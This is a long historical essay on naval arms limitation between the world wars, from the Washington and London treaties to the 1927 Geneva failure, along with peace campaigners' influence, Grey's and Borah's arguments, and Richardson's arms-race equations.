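# Public disarmament movements and the limitation of navies between the world wars

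## What was agreed about navies between the wars, and what would count as explaining it?

Between 1921 and 1936 the governments with the largest navies met four times to set ceilings on their fleets, and three of the meetings ended in a treaty. A fifth and much bigger gathering, the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34, also dealt with armies and air forces and produced no agreement. People at the time called all of this "disarmament", but "naval limitation" is more exact, since a navy below its ceiling could still build up to it.

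In the same years, private peace organisations in the United States, Britain and Japan campaigned for agreement. Historians disagree about how much they contributed to the treaties. Judging this requires knowing what the governments signed, what they failed to sign, and what evidence could show that campaigners affected the outcome.

### Ships, tons and guns

Capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, were the largest gun-armed warships. Cruisers were smaller and faster. They scouted for the battle fleet, guarded merchant convoys and hunted enemy merchant ships. Destroyers and submarines were smaller still. Aircraft carriers were so new that the first treaty classed the existing ones as experimental.

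Negotiators compared fleets by tonnage, which measured their ships' displacement. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. The treaties counted "standard" displacement, the weight of a ship manned, armed and ready for sea but with no fuel aboard. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the talks based on American, British and Japanese sources, notes that tonnage was the simplest measure because guns, speed and armour usually went with it. The calibre of a ship's guns, the width of their bore, also mattered. A sailor could load a 100-pound six-inch shell by hand, but an eight-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery. Navies called a cruiser with eight-inch guns "heavy" and one with six-inch guns "light", and a conference in 1927 broke down over the difference between the two.

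### Washington, 1921–22

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships and scrap many of those they had. The treaty that followed in February 1922, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3, with 1.67 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Apart from a few named exceptions, the powers could not lay down any capital ships for ten years, a period that became known as the "holiday". About 40 per cent of the capital ships afloat or being built were to be eliminated, according to Davies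 (2008), in *Transnational Campaigning for Disarmament*.

In return for Japan accepting a lower limit, the three Pacific powers promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have had hardly any ports to support it.

The 5:5 ratio between Britain and America was to be reached over time. Britain began with 22 capital ships totalling 580,450 tons and the United States with 18 totalling 500,650, and American officers complained that truly equal strength was years away. The agreement had a larger gap in its limits on ships smaller than battleships. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and the British then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, which were their defence against submarines. The powers settled for limiting each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, without limiting the number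 of ships. The maximum size soon became the standard. In 1923 the British naval staff recommended seventeen 10,000-ton cruisers, and the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the American navy on ships, asked for sixteen.

### Why Geneva failed in 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to close the cruiser gap. The Americans, British and Japanese met from 20 June to 4 August 1927; France sent only unofficial observers. The delegates' closing statement, reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 1 to September 1* (1927), sets out the deadlock. The Americans wanted 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan, with each navy free to choose its ships and guns within the Washington limits. The British wanted a strict limit on the number of 10,000-ton, eight-inch cruisers and a second,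 smaller class with six-inch guns. They argued that the largest ship allowed would otherwise become the standard ship. The Japanese wanted low totals for every navy. They offered to build no eight-inch cruisers until 1936, except those already authorised, if they could have 315,000 tons of surface ships below the capital-ship class.

Geography explains most of this. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so its officers wanted big cruisers that could carry fuel for long voyages, and these could also take the bigger gun. Britain asked for seventy cruisers because it had trade routes across the world to patrol. Within the American maximum of 300,000 tons, they would have averaged under 4,300 tons each, when an ordinary cruiser of the period displaced 6,000 to 7,500. Both governments could endorse "parity" in the abstract, but the British had an empire that the Americans did not, and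 took the word to mean enough ships to cover it rather than equal tonnage, as the Americans did.

The delegates provisionally agreed on destroyers and submarines, and in July the British and Japanese worked out a possible cruiser compromise. The British Cabinet then called its delegates home. After a stormy session, it sided with Winston Churchill, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Admiral Beatty, the head of the navy, and insisted on the six-inch gun. Coolidge told his secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, that the Americans had made a fair offer and should not deviate from it. One of the British delegates, Lord Robert Cecil, resigned from the government at the end of August, writing that he and most of the Cabinet disagreed on "the broad policy of disarmament".

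Contemporaries blamed the other side for the failure. The Spectator (1927), a London weekly, held that the Americans refused to move from their total-tonnage formula, while the later study *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* gives the immediate cause as America's failure to win concessions from Britain. Fanning looks beyond the cruiser dispute to the presidents' political positions. Warren Harding, president in 1921, needed a success to unite his party. Coolidge, who was popular and had a booming economy, wanted an agreement only if he had to give up little for it. Fanning also records Kellogg's observation that the United States had nothing to offer. It had half-built battleships to give up in 1921, but no comparable lead in cruisers to trade away in 1927.

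One of these explanations is about political will and the other is about bargaining strength. The next conference does not help to tell them apart, because by 1930 both countries had leaders who cared more about agreement and Congress had voted money for a large cruiser programme.

### London 1930, and the end of the system

The new leaders were Herbert Hoover, elected president in 1928, and Ramsay MacDonald, who became prime minister in 1929. They settled the outline of a cruiser bargain before the London Conference met. The treaty of April 1930, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the capital-ship holiday to the end of 1936, took nine more capital ships out of the battle fleets, and for the first time put ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Together with the Washington figures, the three main navies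 now had these limits:

| Class of ship (tons) | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
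| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four classes limited in 1930, Japan's combined total was just under 70 per cent of America's. History books give this ratio as "10:10:7", though the reference site American Foreign Relations wrongly applies it to capital ships and carriers.

The negotiators got around the cruiser problem they had failed to solve at Geneva by letting the United States exchange some heavy cruisers for a fixed tonnage of light ones. The treaty allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers and Britain fifteen, but the United States could replace each of its last three with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it had replaced all three, it would have had fifteen heavy cruisers and 338,998 tons of cruisers in all, two tons less than the British total.

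France and Italy did not accept the new ceilings, so the other three powers added an escape clause. Any of the three could exceed its limits if an outside power's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the other two could then build in proportion.

The World Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932 with a draft convention that left every figure blank. France wanted security guarantees before it disarmed (the "indirect approach"). Britain and the United States held that security would follow from disarming (the "direct approach"). Hitler withdrew Germany in October 1933, and the conference adjourned for good in June 1934.

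That December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty in two years. It asked for full parity at a second London conference, which opened in December 1935, and its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The American press took this calmly. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the Los Angeles Times: "So now for a naval race!" Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March. Its text, given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, did not limit the total size of any navy. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required each country to notify the others four months before laying one down. The Washington ceilings lapsed on the last day of 1936.

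### Four ways to explain the record

An explanation has to fit the whole sequence: agreement on battleships in 1922, failure on cruisers in 1927, agreement on cruisers in 1930, and collapse by 1936. The wish for peace and the wish to save money were both present throughout the 1920s, so neither can explain by itself why one conference succeeded and the next failed.

If power determined what was agreed, the ratios should follow what each country was able to build, and a government should leave the treaties once it expects to do better alone. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives a version of this explanation. Britain was producing only a quarter as much steel as America by 1913, and in Hall's account the treaties let it hand over naval supremacy gracefully, under the name of parity. Japan's exit also fits. The United States in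 1921 is harder to explain this way, because it could afford a naval race better than any other country but proposed to end it.

An institutional account explains results by who controls the decision, whether cabinets, navy boards, legislatures or the machinery of the League of Nations. If it is right, results should change when different people run the talks, even if fleets and budgets stay the same. Some evidence supports this. Hughes overruled his admirals in 1921, naval experts had far more say in 1927, and afterwards governments concluded that technical specialists should go back to advising.

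If governments limited their navies to save money, we would expect them to reach agreements when treasuries were short, to limit the most expensive ships first, and to lose interest once politicians saw shipyards as a source of jobs.

An ideational explanation gives beliefs, norms or public opinion as the cause. If it is right, governments should have negotiated after public campaigns and made concessions that neither their navies nor their treasuries required. American Foreign Relations is dismissive of this explanation, saying that only the most single-minded analyst would find much altruism in the American positions. But an ideational explanation does not require altruism, because a president who signs a treaty out of self-interest, to please voters who want peace, is still responding to public opinion.

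Fanning ranks pressure groups below the memory of the world war and the desire to save money. This counts against the influence of the organisations but not of ideas, because the memory of the war and the conviction that it must not happen again are beliefs held by the public. The influence of these beliefs and the influence of the people who campaigned on them need separate evidence.

### The campaigners

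Martin Ceadel, a historian of the British peace movement, distinguishes pacifists, who reject all war, from "pacificists", who think reform can abolish war but may accept force until then. Davies applies the distinction to the international campaign and finds that the most significant peace organisations were pacificist. A pacificist group could therefore applaud a treaty that left Britain with over half a million tons of battleships without contradicting its principles.

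The League of Nations Union (LNU), the largest British peace organisation, supported the League, arbitration and collective security, the principle that League members should act together against an aggressor. In the United States, the National Council for the Prevention of War (NCPW), led by Frederick Libby, a Congregationalist minister turned Quaker, served as a clearing house for peace groups. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), with Jane Addams as its international president, had national sections in many countries and was closer to pacifism. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace preferred quiet visits to statesmen over mass campaigns. In Japan, the League of Nations Association had good access to ministers, but its Foreign Ministry subsidy limited its independence.

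### What would count as influence

A campaign can put an issue on a government's agenda. It can change a decision, such as whether to sign a treaty or vote for a ship. It can also change a treaty's terms, for example by lowering the number of heavy cruisers allowed from eighteen to fifteen. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. Davies credits the campaigners with keeping general disarmament near the top of the international agenda for a decade, but finds that they failed to get the convention they wanted. On terms, Fanning reports that peace workers rarely pressed for changes to technical positions, partly because few of them understood the details.

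The simplest check on a claim that a campaign influenced a decision is whether the campaign's pressure came first. This check can rule a campaign out, but it can't prove influence, because many things precede a decision without causing it.

Government papers are better evidence, especially private ones in which ministers or officials say that they are acting because of public feeling. But a minister may cite public opinion as an excuse for something already settled. Governments also had to guess at opinion, because there were no national polls until the mid-1930s. American presidents judged it from the New York newspapers, friends, Congress and the pressure groups themselves, so they could mistake the views of a well-organised group for those of the public.

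The most informative cases are those in which public opinion favored one outcome and the other causes favored another. Geneva in 1927 is a fairly weak case of this kind. Peace groups wanted a treaty and the two navies' cruiser requirements prevented one, but American peace groups had spent much of the previous year on other issues, including the World Court and a dispute with Mexico, and had seldom worked together.

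Last, countries with stronger movements should behave differently from countries with weaker ones, allowing for how open each political system was to outside groups. This is hard to test because there are only three main cases, and they differ in more than their peace movements. The United States, for example, had the most energetic campaigners but also had an ocean on either side.

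## Why did people after 1918 believe that arms races cause wars?

People believed that arms races cause wars even before the First World War. Smith (2020), citing the historian Joseph Maiolo, notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that people were already using the phrase "arms race" in the nineteenth century. The war then provided an example. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet across the North Sea from Britain, and Britain built more ships to stay ahead, while the continental powers enlarged their armies. In 1914 they all went to war, and afterwards many people thought the build-up had caused it.

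### Grey's account of 1914

The best-known version of this argument came from Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary from 1905 to 1916. Grey (1925), in *Twenty-Five Years*, describes one country enlarging its army and building railways towards a frontier, and its neighbour doing the same. Each calls its own preparations precautions, and the neighbour adds, with some justice, that it did not begin the competition. Governments armed to feel secure but became afraid instead. France was afraid after its defeat in 1870, and Britain became afraid when Germany started building its big fleet. Finally Germany "became afraid that she would presently be afraid", and attacked while its leaders still expected to win.

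Grey was also defending his own record. Critics said that a bigger British army would have prevented the war. He answered by imagining that a minister in 1905 had persuaded the Cabinet to raise an expeditionary force of 500,000 men by conscription. The army would have cost at least £100 million a year, more than twice what Parliament actually voted. To get the money, ministers would have had to explain every year, more and more bluntly, that the army was for fighting Germany. Grey argued that the Germans would have heard this too and struck before the army was ready.

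This is a good argument against starting to build a deterrent late, but it doesn't show that existing forces fail to deter. Grey also didn't want to give up the British fleet. He thought naval superiority was a matter of life or death for a country that lived on overseas trade. Before the war, Britain had offered Germany a pause in shipbuilding, or "naval holiday", but the offer assumed that Britain would keep its lead. Grey suspected that the British offers had backfired, and that Admiral Tirpitz, who directed German naval policy, may have built faster because he took them as a sign that Britain was tiring.

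Grey's memoirs appeared three years after the Washington treaty, so they can't have helped to bring it about. There are better sources for what people believed before the treaty.

### The Covenant and Senator Borah

By 1919 the belief that arms races cause wars was part of international law. Members of the League of Nations recognised in Article 8 of its Covenant that peace "requires the reduction of national armaments to the lowest point consistent with national safety" (U.S. State Department, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*). The League Council was to draw up plans for the reductions. Once governments had adopted the limits, none could exceed them without the Council's agreement. Members also promised to exchange full information about their arms programmes, and agreed that the private manufacture of munitions was open to "grave objections".

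President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points had used the phrase "domestic safety", which suggests forces just large enough to keep order at home. The phrase "national safety" left every government free to argue that its own safety required more battleships. Wilson himself treated arms as a bargaining tool, not only as a danger. American Foreign Relations reports that during the Paris peace conference he urged Congress to pay for 156 warships to win political concessions from the British, and that he won some concessions.

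The victors promised Germany in June 1919 that its acceptance of disarmament would "facilitate and hasten" a general reduction of armaments, and that they would open negotiations for one immediately. German governments could therefore complain of a broken promise for as long as the victors stayed armed.

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho whose resolution in Congress had called for naval talks, brought the argument to American voters. Two months before the Washington Conference, Borah (1921), in *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*, called huge armaments "one of the most prolific causes of war". He wrote that after twenty years of naval rivalry, the United States and Japan might fight over any barren rock in the Pacific. He rejected the view of the Australian prime minister, William Hughes, that the powers had to settle their Pacific disputes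 first. Borah thought that countries that kept building fleets while they negotiated were threatening each other, and that disputes would be easier to settle once the race had stopped. He was not a pacifist and accepted that force could sometimes be righteous.

But much of the article is about tax. Borah argued that Germany, without an army or navy to pay for, could put its energy into industry, while the countries that had beaten it taxed their own businesses to build warships. This makes it hard to separate the explanation based on ideas from the economic one. A reader whom Borah convinced might have wanted fewer battleships to prevent war or to save money, and would have written the same letter to Congress either way.

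### The argument in steps

Put together, the case that Grey and Borah made looks like this:

1. A country's arms frighten its neighbours, whatever it means to do with them.
2. Frightened neighbours arm in turn.
3. If nothing interrupts this, it ends in war.
4. So agreed cuts make war less likely.

Arms often frighten neighbours, but much depends on whose they are and where. Grey notes that Britain did not fear the German army, which the rest of Europe dreaded, because Britain was an island. The British worried about the German fleet. Suspicion mattered too. Grey complains that officials in Berlin looked for a hidden motive behind everything a British government did, and people who think like that will find even a small force alarming.

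Countries have clearly armed because others did. Before the war Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, so any large foreign programme led more or less automatically to a British one. But governments also arm for domestic reasons, such as the ambitions of their officers or the interests of arms makers. Smith cites the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thinks that national armaments policies mostly follow their own internal logic and that action and reaction explain little. Some of Grey's own evidence supports this view. German civilian ministers saw that the fleet was ruining relations with Britain and tried to slow its construction, but the admirals had the Emperor's support. Grey also thought that Germany had no reason to be afraid after 1870, so on his account the process began with a country that was not frightened.

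Whether arms races end in war, and whether agreed cuts would help, are harder questions, and governments in the 1920s disagreed about them.

### Disarm first, or security first?

Britain and the United States took the direct approach of disarming first because they thought that arms cause fear, while France and its allies thought that fear causes arms and took the indirect approach of seeking security first. France had a particular grievance because, as Davies explains, it had accepted the disarmament clauses of the peace settlement in return for security guarantees, then lost the guarantees when the United States failed to ratify.

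Either side could appeal to Article 8, which mentions both national safety and the common enforcement of international obligations. Miller, in *The Geneva Protocol*, reads it as treating disarmament and security as "correlative problems". The League's first proposals, the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance and then the Geneva Protocol of 1924, would have strengthened collective security in exchange for a commitment to disarm, but the British government would not support them.

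American Foreign Relations attributes the Washington treaty partly to the United States, Britain and Japan having temporarily settled their political differences, especially over China. If so, the treaty owed a good deal to the indirect approach, even though it looks at first like a success for the direct approach.

Navalists, the officers and campaigners who wanted larger fleets, rejected both approaches. They believed that a country invites attack if it is too weak to deter it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Haunted Quest* (1953) still defended this position, claiming that every arms limitation convention had failed and calling the serviceman the "active guardian" of peace. Tirpitz had gone further and claimed that a strong fleet made rivals more likely to compromise. In his memoirs he wrote that the German fleet had made Britain willing to reach agreements about the Baghdad Railway and the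 Portuguese colonies. Grey, who negotiated both agreements, replied that the fleet had nothing to do with them and had made conciliation harder. Both men had reputations to protect, but Grey had direct knowledge of why he had negotiated.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is evidence against the navalists' view, because Britain had the world's strongest navy and it did not deter Germany. They could answer that Britain's threat to fight was unclear. The British Cabinet was divided about fighting until Germany invaded Belgium, so German leaders had some grounds for hoping that Britain would stay out.

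### Richardson's equations

All these people made claims about how one country's arms affect another's, and their contemporary Lewis Fry Richardson put those claims into mathematics. Richardson was a British physicist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in France during the war. He published his first paper on the causes of war at his own expense in 1919 and returned to the subject in 1935, after the Geneva disarmament conference failed (Ashford, 2004, *Richardson, Lewis Fry*). Time magazine reported his equations while Italy was mobilising against Abyssinia. They came too late to influence the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but they show what has to be true for the disarmers to be right.

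Let x and y be the levels of arms of two countries. Then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. The terms *ky* and *lx* are its reaction to the other country's arms. The terms *ax* and *by* are how much the cost of its own arms slows that growth. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, and are positive if a country is dissatisfied and negative if it is content.

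Arms stop changing when the right-hand sides of both equations are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl), provided that ab and kl differ. If ab is greater than kl, cost restrains the two countries more than fear drives them, and they return to this balance after a disturbance. If kl is greater, even a small disturbance can move them further and further from it.

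Two identical countries with a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, with time measured in years, react mildly to each other but have grievances. They settle at 20 each, where every year the rival's arms add 10, the grievance adds 10, and cost takes away 20. If a treaty cuts both to 10, each starts to rearm by 5 a year, and after four years both are back above 18. The cut doesn't last because it did nothing about the grievances, which is roughly what the French were saying.

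Now let k = l = 1.5 and g = h = −10. Both countries are content, but each reacts strongly to the other's arms. The balance is again at 20, where 30 of fear offsets 20 of cost and 10 of goodwill. If both start at 22, they pass 25 within two years and reach 60 within six. If both start at 18, they reach zero in under five years. Identical countries like these race if their combined total is above 40 and disarm if it is below 40.

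Richardson's model states the disarmers' claim exactly. Two countries that want nothing from each other can still get into a race, and a modest agreed cut, from 22 to 18, turns the race into disarmament. This works only if the countries react to each other strongly enough (kl greater than ab) and have no grievances. If they react strongly and do have grievances, they race from any starting point, and no cut will hold unless the grievances are removed. Richardson pointed out that mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent. He also thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness, which would make the cases where a cut can work more common than they look.

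### How well do the equations fit 1914?

Richardson tested them on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. If the two sides are alike, adding the equations together gives a simple prediction: plotted against the combined budget, the yearly increase should lie on a straight line. The Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives his figures:

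| Years | Average combined budget (£ million) | Increase (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 |

The points lie very close to a line that reaches zero at about £195 million. Richardson took trade between the alliances as a measure of their goodwill, and concluded that this goodwill had been enough to offset £195 million of arms spending. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, so on his reading, spending about 2 per cent less would have kept the peace.

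That is far too much to conclude from four points. As Smith observes, exponential growth in spending fits the equations, but it would also result if each country were arming for domestic reasons, or if both were reacting to a third country. Adding the budgets together also hides uneven growth in individual countries. German spending was slightly lower in 1911 than in 1909, then jumped from £68 million to £95 million in 1913. The data also exclude Britain, so the best-known evidence for the arms-race model omits the Royal Navy and the race that people interested in naval limitation cared most about.

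The equations also leave out the decision to go to war and contain only arms that grow without limit. Professor Piaggio, a critic of Richardson's, said that infinite spending sounded more like bankruptcy than war. Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt in this way, and that the strain of a race could make war feel like a relief. The equations leave out strategy too. Richardson said that he was describing what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but signing a treaty involves stopping to think. Three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable, which matters for a system built around America, Britain and Japan. Warships also take years to build, and *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds time lags to the equations for this sort of reason.

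If each country in Richardson's model reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, instead of to the rival's total, the system is always stable and runaway races can't happen. Richardson rejected this version because arms races do occur, but naval officers who argued about ratios were often thinking about gaps.

### Do arms races end in war?

Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, so most wars start without one. The disarmers could accept this, because their claim that arms races are dangerous allowed for other causes of war.

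In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tested the claim that arms races cause wars, using 99 serious disputes between great powers since 1816. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came during an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics soon traced this large gap to his methods. He had counted each world war as many separate wars, one for each pair of countries, and other researchers could not reproduce his index of arms races. In 1983 Paul Diehl recounted with different rules and found that war followed 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up (25 per cent) and 10 of 74 without one (14 per cent). A different outcome in one or two disputes could erase that gap.

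Later researchers mostly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, such as between long-standing rivals with a territorial dispute. They still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does. Countries that expect to fight will buy weapons, so arms races and wars would tend to occur together even if the weapons did not make war more likely. There may also be too few large cases to settle the question. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, counted only three great arms races and called his own equations a caricature. Two of the three had ended in war, and the third, between the United States and the Soviet Union, later ended without a war between them.

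Historians of 1914 support Grey's view more than the statistics do, but they now put more blame on the race between armies than on the naval race. David Stevenson, in *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996), treats the build-up of armies as a necessary condition for the war. David Herrmann, in *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (1996), thinks it helped to bring on the war because leaders feared they were losing their chance of winning. This is close to what Grey wrote about Germany. By 1912 Britain had kept its lead at sea and Germany was turning back to its army, though the German fleet had by then helped to push Britain towards France and Russia.

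So the belief that arms races cause wars was partly right about 1914, but it was truer of armies than of navies. The interwar powers managed to limit only their navies.

### What the belief led campaigners to ask for

If arms themselves are the danger, any agreed cut is a gain, and its details matter less than reaching an agreement. A campaigner who believed this could demand a conference at once, without studying gun calibres much or waiting for diplomats to settle disputes over China or the Rhine. Borah had asked for such a conference in 1921.

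The belief that arms races cause wars also led campaigners towards general disarmament, covering all countries and all weapons, since a country that disarmed alone would still have armed neighbours to fear. The international movement agreed on this goal but not on what it involved. Davies finds that activists fitted their proposals to the politics of their own country, and so gave the public the impression that a general convention was possible without much change in national policy. This was easy in Britain and America for supporters of the direct approach, who believed that security would follow disarmament and so did not have to ask their governments to promise France anything.

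Some campaigners tried to address disarmament and security together. In 1924 a committee of private American citizens, among them the historian James Shotwell, wrote a draft treaty "of disarmament and security". The League Council voted unanimously to send it to governments as an official document. The Foreign Policy Association's *Text of the Draft Treaty of Disarmament and Security* (1924) called this step unprecedented. In Germany, general disarmament was popular for reasons that had little to do with Grey's spiral. Many supporters there wanted the other powers to reduce their arms to Germany's level or, if they refused, wanted a justification for German rearmament.

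## Did public opinion bring about the Washington Conference?

The votes and dates partly support the view that Senator Borah roused the public and the public changed Harding's mind about the navy. In December 1920, Harding, then president-elect, came back from a Caribbean holiday asking for "a big navy and a big merchant marine", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Borah introduced his first resolution for naval talks the same month. When his article on naval disarmament appeared in September 1921, Harding had already called the conference it argued for.

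### From Borah's resolution to Harding's invitation

Borah proposed in December 1920 that the United States, Britain and Japan halve their naval building for five years. Japan had said it would be unwise to disarm while the Americans were free to build, and The Harvard Crimson, in *Practical Disarmament* (1920), praised the resolution as a clear answer to that objection. The outgoing navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, was meanwhile asking Congress for $600 million and warning against a naval holiday. The old Congress ended without adopting the resolution. Borah tried again in the spring with an amendment to the naval funding bill.

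Harding tried to stop him. On 4 May he persuaded the Republican leader of the House to shelve all disarmament resolutions until he was ready to take up the matter himself, according to a cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Disarmament* (1921). The votes over the next two months went like this:

| Date (1921) | Chamber and question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Senate: test vote on a larger navy | 45–23 in favour |
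| 25 May | Senate: Borah's amendment | 74–0 in favour |
| By 28 May | Senate: let the president pause building until a conference | Decisively against |
| 29 June | House: Borah's amendment | 330–4 in favour |
| 6 July | Senate: final text of the navy bill | 43–7 in favour |

Historians usually quote the unanimous Senate vote for a conference, but the votes just before and after it matter as much. JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021), citing the New York Tribune, reports that senators who wanted a "great navy" had won comfortably the day before. The Taranaki Daily News reported that within days the Senate refused even to let Harding suspend construction at his own discretion. Senators could vote for a conference without political risk, because it could please voters who wanted disarmament without annoying those who wanted ships.

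On 27 May the House leader, Frank Mondell, confirmed after talking to Harding that the president still opposed the amendment (JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021)). By 6 June Republicans on the House foreign affairs committee were offering a substitute that endorsed Harding's own "declared purpose" of calling a conference. The dispute by then was over who would get the credit and how much Harding could settle beforehand. Senators objected strongly to his idea of working out an agreement in secret first. JFK+50's *That Path Led to the World War* (2021) takes its title from one senator's remark that secret dealing had led to the last war.

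Harding stopped contesting the wording at the end of June. He wrote to Mondell that he cared more about "the favourable attitude of Congress than the form of the expression", and the House adopted Borah's version with only four members against (*Armaments Limitation*, a Press Association cable of July 1921). The administration made its first informal proposal to the other powers on 8 July (Office of the Historian, *List of Papers*). The amendment had no legal force until the navy bill became law four days later, and even then it only authorised and requested Harding to invite Britain and Japan.

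All this is good evidence that Congress hurried Harding, but weaker evidence that he would never have called a conference otherwise. During the 1920 election campaign he had suggested that an informal association of nations might meet to discuss common problems, and he thought disarmament a suitable first topic. He also faced a deadline unrelated to Borah, because Britain's alliance with Japan was due to expire in 1921 and the Americans did not want it renewed. Fanning reports that Lord Lee of Fareham, the minister in charge of the British navy, hinted to Washington that disarmament would be harder to arrange once London and Tokyo had signed a new alliance. Harding would therefore have had a reason to act that summer even without a peace movement.

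### Who campaigned, and when

Fanning credits organised peace groups with doing much to promote the conference. They included the WILPF, the Women's Peace Society, the Women's World Disarmament Committee, the Carnegie Endowment and the Federal Council of Churches. Some of the pressure came from very small groups, such as a men's Sunday club at a Congregational church in New Britain, Connecticut, whose resolution "in favor of real disarmament" is listed in the Congressional Record (1921). Newspapers took up the cause over the winter of 1920–21, and so did students. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, the editors of the Daily Princetonian assumed that every sane person favoured some disarmament.

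Many of the organisations that people associate with the campaign were formed after Harding had called the conference, so they can't have caused the invitation. The Waikato Times' *Washington Conference* (1921) reported that the labour leader Samuel Gompers announced a committee of a hundred prominent men and women in October 1921. Its members said in the General Committee on the Limitation of Armament's *Declaration and Membership* that they had come together to help in "crystallizing public opinion" on the conference. The National Council for the Limitation of Armaments, which later became the NCPW, also dates from that autumn.

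The campaigners were also less formidable than they might sound. Lucia Ames Mead, a veteran peace campaigner, offered in October to go to Washington to meet newspapermen and members of Congress, speak at parlour meetings and write to the papers. She warned Jane Addams that "Everything in Washington is horribly expensive," but said she would be content with a small room and restaurant meals (*Lucia Ames Mead to Jane Addams, October 13, 1921*). Campaigners who wanted the conference to succeed also had to avoid looking like its opponents. In December, Mead and Emily Greene Balch complained to the Washington Post that it had reported one of their parades as a protest against the conference (*Emily Greene Balch and Lucia Ames Mead to the Editor*, 1921). They said the parade was against war and the meeting before it had proposed constructive measures.

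Davies reports that people sent fourteen million items of correspondence to the Advisory Committee, a panel of citizens that Harding appointed to assist the American delegation. That would be one item for every eight Americans, children included, or about 160,000 for each day of the conference. A total that large must include many printed cards, form letters and petition signatures, so organised drives probably produced most of it, though the total doesn't show what share.

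Organised mail is still evidence of some public support, since somebody had to agree to sign each card. But this mail arrived while the conference was sitting, so it cannot explain why Harding called the conference. It could only have affected what the delegates did there, and it went to a committee that had little say in that.

### Hughes's speech of 12 November

Harding and Hughes faced public pressure, but they also tried to use the press themselves. Harding owned a newspaper and understood publicity. *Reporting the Battle for Peace* (Raza, 2022), a thesis based on Hughes's papers and the American press, finds that both men set out to use newspaper coverage as a diplomatic tool, partly to outflank Borah. They also remembered that Woodrow Wilson had kept reporters at a distance and then failed to win the Senate's support for the Treaty of Versailles.

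Harding told Senator Henry Cabot Lodge over dinner that he wanted the navy's six new battle cruisers built, but thought the conference had to open with an offer that would "satisfy the desires of the country". Lodge, an American delegate, did not believe for a moment that Britain or Japan would accept the offer, and expected them to be blamed for the failure. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, Harding asked his navy secretary for a plan "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country of his honesty and to guarantee the support of Congress if European powers refused it. He meant to "talk sweetly and patiently" to the foreign powers first and threaten them with a naval arms race if that failed.

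Hughes prepared the offer with a few trusted advisers and kept it secret. The conference opened on 12 November, the day after Harding had dedicated the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. Members of Congress and reporters filled the hall, and William Jennings Bryan, a three-time presidential candidate, led the cheering from the gallery. The foreign delegates expected a speech of welcome, but Hughes proposed an immediate stop to building capital ships and read out a list of ships to be scrapped, including British and Japanese ones. The navy's General Board had wanted parity with Britain at 820,000 tons of capital ships, while Hughes offered parity at about 500,000.

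The plan surprised the admirals of all three countries, and they could do little about it because it was immediately popular. If Hughes had sent the same figures in a diplomatic note, naval staffs could have spent months disputing them. Instead, a government that wanted to refuse would have had to do so in front of the world's press. Winston Churchill, then a member of the British government, welcomed the plan, telling the American ambassador that his hat was "as high as he could throw it".

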